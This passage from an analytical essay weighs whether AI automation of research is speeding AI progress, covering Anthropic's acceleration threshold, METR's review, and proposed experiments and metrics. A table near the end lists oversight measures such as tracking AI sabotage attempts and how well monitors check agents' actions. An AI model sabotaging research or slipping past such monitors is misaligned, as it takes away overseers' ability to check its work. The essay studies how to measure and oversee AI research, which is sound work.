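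Giving compute half the weight in research effort would halve both numbers. The two surveys also used different questions and methods. A doubled pace and a 12-fold reported uplift could therefore both be real without the loop having crossed the threshold, though this isn't enough to reject Cotra's extrapolation.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would matter a great deal to the forecast, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

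### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Having AI write most of a company's code does not seem to be enough to double the pace of progress. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet in October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

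The following month, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account in an interview reported by The News International. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. AI's contribution may have grown between the two statements. AI can also do much of the work without speeding up progress. The October report is better evidence about the pace because it relied on an index measured over time.

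OpenAI's data are mixed. A report it published in November shows that researchers' use of coding tools had grown about tenfold since July and that lines of code per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that the report should make people more skeptical of METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, Grendel1209 would expect a large effect at OpenAI as well.

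The comparison is weaker if OpenAI's researchers were short of compute. Faster coding can't produce many more experiments without spare chips to run them on, and researchers may also have chosen to run larger or better experiments instead of more of them. If Anthropic expanded research compute faster than OpenAI did, the same coding tools could have had different effects at the two companies. That would support Tadepalli's view that compute caused much of the speed-up.

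OpenAI has sped up by one measure, pretraining loss, which has fallen several times faster since early 2026 than it did before. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI accelerating the research. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied the research it had accumulated all at once in a model known as Spud. Spud appeared around March 2026, when the faster trend began. Solving those problems would have let OpenAI quickly train larger models with computing power it already had. Gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation unless a better one is found.

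### Anthropic's threshold

The cause matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

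Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was a factor of just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the data in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

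In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic soon changed its position. In its filing to sell shares to the public, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Four days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

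METR's estimate of 1.9 doesn't show whether the observed pace meets the first condition, because METR didn't compare that pace with Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before AI helped. Its comparison period was the time before October 2025, and Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of it. If the fastest sustained rate before AI helped had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the current 29 points would be only 1.45 times as fast.

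The second condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause, which is much easier to show than an 80 percent share. Tadepalli's argument still matters because the condition separates AI's automation of research from faster growth in compute. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made that compute more useful, the same chips could be counted under either cause.

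## Measurements and experiments that would separate the causes

Steady trends can't show what is driving AI progress, so researchers have to change one possible cause and see what happens. The table lists four such changes and the result each explanation predicts.

| Change | If chips and people drive progress | If AI amplifies their effect | If the loop sustains itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take AI away from some research teams | Their output barely changes | Their output falls | Their output falls |
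| Hold research compute fixed | Progress slows | Progress slows by about the same percentage | Progress keeps speeding up |
| Hold all outside inputs fixed | Progress fades | Progress fades more gently | Progress keeps speeding up |
| Give teams a new model at different dates | Early teams gain nothing | Early teams gain less than 15 percent per ECI point | Early teams gain more than 15 percent per ECI point |

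Cunningham and colleagues calculate the 15 percent threshold with r = 1. With r = 2.1, it would be about 7 percent.

Holding all outside inputs fixed is the most direct test of self-sustaining acceleration, but a company that stopped hiring and buying chips would fall behind its competitors. The freeze would also have to last a long time, because in the earlier example the accelerating and fading loops reached their second doubling only about a month apart, after nearly a year. Even a long freeze couldn't distinguish AI's help from ideas that are easy to find, because progress would respond to the freeze the same way in either case.

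### Removing AI and removing chips

Suppose AI triples a team's research effort. If the company takes AI away, that effort falls by two-thirds. If AI had contributed nothing and ideas were just easy to find, the effort wouldn't change. Removing AI therefore separates two explanations that fit every record of outside inputs and efficiency equally well.

We would learn less about AI by halving a team's research compute. If labor and compute have equal weights, research effort falls by 29 percent whether people or AI agents supply the labor. The size of the drop mainly shows how heavily research depends on hardware. We could also use it to estimate an upper limit on the strength of the loop, since a large weight on compute leaves a small one for labor of any kind. The company would have to cut only the chips used for experiments, because cutting those that run its agents would also reduce AI's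 help.

The loop gain depends on how much AI's help grows from one model to the next, so a large drop after removing AI doesn't prove that the loop is strong. If an old model and a new one both triple a team's effort, AI has provided a one-off speed-up. Suppose instead that the old model doubles effort and the new one triples it, and that the new one scores five ECI points higher. Effort then rises by about 8 percent per point, and with r at 1, the loop gain is 0.53. A trial that compares two models is therefore more informative than one that compares AI with no AI.

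### Trials with different models

Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomized trial that measures how much a more capable model raises productivity. A company could run one by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams first. The main downside for the company is the work that the other teams lose while they wait. The main flaw in the measurement is that teams share code and ideas, so the waiting teams also benefit from the new model and the measured gap is too small. People also need time to learn what a new model can do.

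The company should keep each team's compute fixed during the trial. Tadepalli argues that laboratories add research compute when AI makes their researchers more productive. A simple comparison of progress before and after a release would then attribute the effect of the added compute to the model.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores only one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching between them raised research productivity by 15 percent. That gain would be hard to distinguish from the current estimate of 9 percent. If otherwise similar teams typically differ from the average by a factor of 1.65, separating the two by two standard errors would take almost 900 teams. With models five points apart, it would take about 35 teams. At Anthropic's recent pace, that means keeping half the teams on models about two months behind.

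Even 35 teams may be too few, because a handful of discoveries can account for much of the progress. If one team happened to find something as valuable as Muon, the training method from the NanoGPT speedrun, the trial could give a badly misleading result.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing people alone, AI alone and people working with AI on the same research tasks. If AI alone did as well as the mixed teams, people would no longer be adding much to those tasks. Such trials are expensive because they require recruiting experts, but adding an AI-only group costs little if researchers have already measured how well people do. Results from different years are hard to compare because the human participants differ.

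### Trials with different amounts of labor and compute

How much AI can accelerate its own development on a fixed supply of chips depends on how well labor can replace experiments. Ho and Whitfill, in their 2025 article on the need for experiments, suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they innovate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labor and compute across teams, but consider this expensive.

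Modest changes in labor are too small to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, well. If labor and compute have equal weights, doubling a team's labor raises its research effort 1.41-fold when σ is 1 and 1.40-fold when σ is 0.83. No feasible trial could detect a difference that small, even though the two values have very different implications for a long-running loop. With a hundredfold increase in labor, the gains would be 10-fold and 6-fold, which are much easier to tell apart.

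Cunningham and colleagues propose AI labor as a cheaper substitute for human labor in these trials. It would also allow larger trials, because a company could run a hundred times as many AI agents but couldn't give a team a hundred times as many people. But agents can run out of improvements they are able to find, as they did in METR's test on the NanoGPT problem, and researchers could mistake such a plateau for a shortage of compute. Giving some of the stalled agents more compute would help tell the two apart, because their progress should resume only if compute was the limit.

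A company could also reach a hundredfold ratio by cutting a team's compute to one percent of the usual amount. This would save chips, but the team could run only small experiments, and some improvements show their full value only in large training runs.

Ho and Whitfill propose testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. If the algorithms usually carry over, researchers can make progress with small experiments, and scarce compute matters less. The final step of the test requires a training run at the frontier, which few organizations can afford. Ho and Whitfill also propose training models on controlled combinations of algorithms and data to find out how much software progress comes from data. Patel and Han have since done this at small scale. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the debate, partly because the growth models used to interpret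 the results could be wrong.

### Three questions for managers

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an even easier method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. This would take a few hours of the managers' time.

The table shows what perfectly accurate managers would answer if λ were 0.6 and labor and compute had equal weights. Doubling compute alone would then have the same effect as doubling researchers alone.

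| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Extra speed with twice the researchers | Extra speed with twice of both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 52% |
| 0.83 | 22% | 52% |
| 1 | 23% | 52% |
| 2.58 | 26% | 52% |

The survey could help rule out a σ near zero, which Whitfill and Wu's estimate suggested when it was based on frontier experiments. If managers said that doubling their researchers would make them 20 percent faster, experiments couldn't be the only thing holding them back. But nobody can judge the difference between 22 and 26 percent, and that difference separates a loop that weakens as AI labor grows from one that strengthens. Managers may also misjudge much larger effects, as the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

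### What laboratories could publish

Laboratories could settle some of these questions without experiments, by publishing figures they already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues consider the biggest unknowns to be how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside laboratories, how research spending is split among inputs, and how much AI contributes to research.

Research effort grows at the average growth rate of its inputs, weighted by the company's spending on each. Suppose that in a year staff doubles, compute for experiments triples and compute for running AI researchers grows tenfold. If these inputs take 40, 55 and 5 percent of spending respectively, research effort grows 2.7-fold. If they take 40, 40 and 20 percent, it grows 3.2-fold. If algorithmic efficiency triples over the same year, r is 1.10 in the first case and 0.93 in the second, so a difference in spending shares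 alone can move the estimate of r from above 1 to below it.

Tadepalli's explanation of the speed-up at Anthropic implies that research compute rose well above its trend. A history of research compute would test this, but outsiders can estimate only total compute spending. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about 3-fold a year. These totals include spending on chips that serve customers, so research compute could have grown faster or slower than the totals.

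Measuring efficiency at several scales would show how much software progress depends on larger training runs. A company could train models with last year's methods and this year's at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations. If the new methods save the same share of compute at each scale, the gain should persist even if the supply of chips stopped growing. If the share rises with scale, some of the measured progress depends on hardware. The company would have to train models that it would never sell.

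The share of advances that AI produced is a useful measure only if the advances are weighted by size. AI systems received credit in about 5 percent of the NanoGPT speedrun's records, but two of their contributions together account for less than 1 percent of the total speed-up on a logarithmic scale, while the Muon optimizer accounts for about 7 percent. A useful log would list each advance, the compute it saved, and whether a person or an AI had the idea, chose the experiment and carried it out.

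Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements, many of which concern whether people can still oversee AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing three measurements of its own.

| Figure | Cunningham and colleagues | Chan and colleagues | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | Shares for people, data, experiments and running AI | Compute's share | Not included |
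| Compute | Amounts by research area, over time | Division among activities | Division in one week |
| Algorithmic efficiency | At several scales | Yearly improvement | Not included |
| Staff | By role and seniority | By team and seniority | Not included |
| AI's part in research | Share of technical advances | Role in major decisions, and how researchers spend their time | Share of work that AI led |
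| Oversight | Not included | Defects, sabotage attempts and what AI may do without approval | How well monitors and people check agents' actions |

Several of Chan and colleagues' metrics can show that AI is doing more of the work, but not that it is causing faster progress. The researchers point out that compute efficiency can rise because of better algorithms, better data or larger training runs. Compute's share of spending should rise if AI replaces researchers, but it would also rise if a company bought more chips. Headcount is ambiguous too, because people may become more valuable while some tasks still require them, and companies might then hire more.

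Chan and colleagues also suggest software that records how researchers divide their time. A shift from writing code to checking AI's code would be strong evidence of automation. The company would still need to measure the results to learn whether automation had sped up research.

Anthropic's figures come closest to the data Cunningham and colleagues want on AI's role in research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. AI at least collaborated in more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

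These ratings apply to tasks rather than advances, so AI could lead a quarter of the work and still contribute a much smaller share of the progress. The compute data cover only July 13 to 20, and IT之家 reports only one research category separately, safety, which accounts for about 6 percent of research compute. Anthropic calls the measurements a prototype and says comparing laboratories would require common methods and independent checks. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data.

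Research compute may be the easiest of the missing figures to get. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a system in which companies would log the chip-hours, purpose and user of every job they run, then publish how much compute goes to research that makes AI more capable. They designed it to verify an agreed slowdown, and they warn that companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With extra auditing, they think the error could be kept to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to show whether a laboratory's research compute had doubled relative to its trend.

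OpenAI and Anthropic have published how their models' pretraining loss has fallen over time. As Kaplan notes, this measure leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. Without figures for the compute used for each model, readers also can't tell how much of the fall came from better software and how much from larger training runs.

### Forecasts for a slowdown in compute

A slowdown in the supply of chips would be a natural experiment. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what it should do to METR's time horizon if progress depends entirely on hardware. They assume that the time horizon rises with effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to the Jones law with compute for experiments as the only input. If training compute and research compute grow at the same rate, then:

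growth of time horizon = k · (1 + r) · growth of compute

Here k is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by one percent. The 1 stands for larger training runs and r for the better algorithms that come from more experiments. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether k is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families over about four orders of magnitude. But it leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive. The comparison also can't test their more controversial assumption, that researchers and AI labor don't limit algorithmic progress.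 That assumption rules out a self-sustaining software loop.

If compute grows more slowly from about 2028, as in OpenAI's own spending projections, the forecast date for AI to first complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability moves from 2029 to 2033. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts a milder effect, because companies would invest more in algorithms. It also predicts that AI will speed up research considerably once time horizons reach tens of hours.

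If compute growth halved and the rate of progress eventually halved too, that would be strong evidence against a self-sustaining loop. It wouldn't show that AI contributes nothing, because an amplifying loop of constant strength multiplies whatever growth comes from outside, and progress would halve with or without such a loop.

The full effect would also take time to appear. Suppose r is 1, λ and β are both 0.6, and compute growth drops from 3-fold to 1.7-fold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale. Growth in the time horizon would be 25 percent lower as soon as the slower growth in training compute reaches new models, about 37 percent lower after 15 months, and close to 50 percent lower only after several years. Someone who measured it after one year could easily mistake the delay for AI making up for the missing chips. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this transition because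 they expect it to be short.

The test would isolate compute only if staff growth continued as before, but the same budgets pay for researchers and chips. The reason for the slowdown also matters, because if investors stopped paying for chips when new models disappointed them, slow progress would have caused the shortage.

### Export controls on chips

Export controls would be a better natural experiment, because a government decides who loses access to chips. Suppose a new rule stops some laboratories from renting advanced chips in overseas data centers, and one of them then takes twice as long between major releases.

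A longer gap between a laboratory's model releases wouldn't prove that its research had slowed, because training takes longer on fewer chips. If training used to take three of the six months between releases, and the laboratory lost two-thirds of its chips, the same training run would take nine months. The gap would grow to a year even if researchers found better algorithms as quickly as before.

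A better test would compare algorithmic efficiency, measured at the same training compute, before and after the rule, both at laboratories that relied heavily on overseas chips and at laboratories that didn't. If efficiency growth slowed only at the laboratories that lost chips, that would suggest that software research depends on hardware. If efficiency kept growing there at the old rate for several years, labor must have replaced experiments, and data on the laboratories' use of AI agents would be needed to tell whether that labor came from people or AI.

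Other changes could produce either result. A laboratory that kept all its chips could still slow down if the developers of stronger models also stopped it from training on their models' output. A laboratory that can't run many experiments may still improve by copying published methods. It may also start looking for algorithms that suit small budgets, or replace the lost chips with others that the rule doesn't cover.

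Such a rule would take away chips for both experiments and running AI agents, so it couldn't isolate AI's contribution. Isolating it would require some laboratories to lose access to a coding model they relied on while keeping their researchers and chips.
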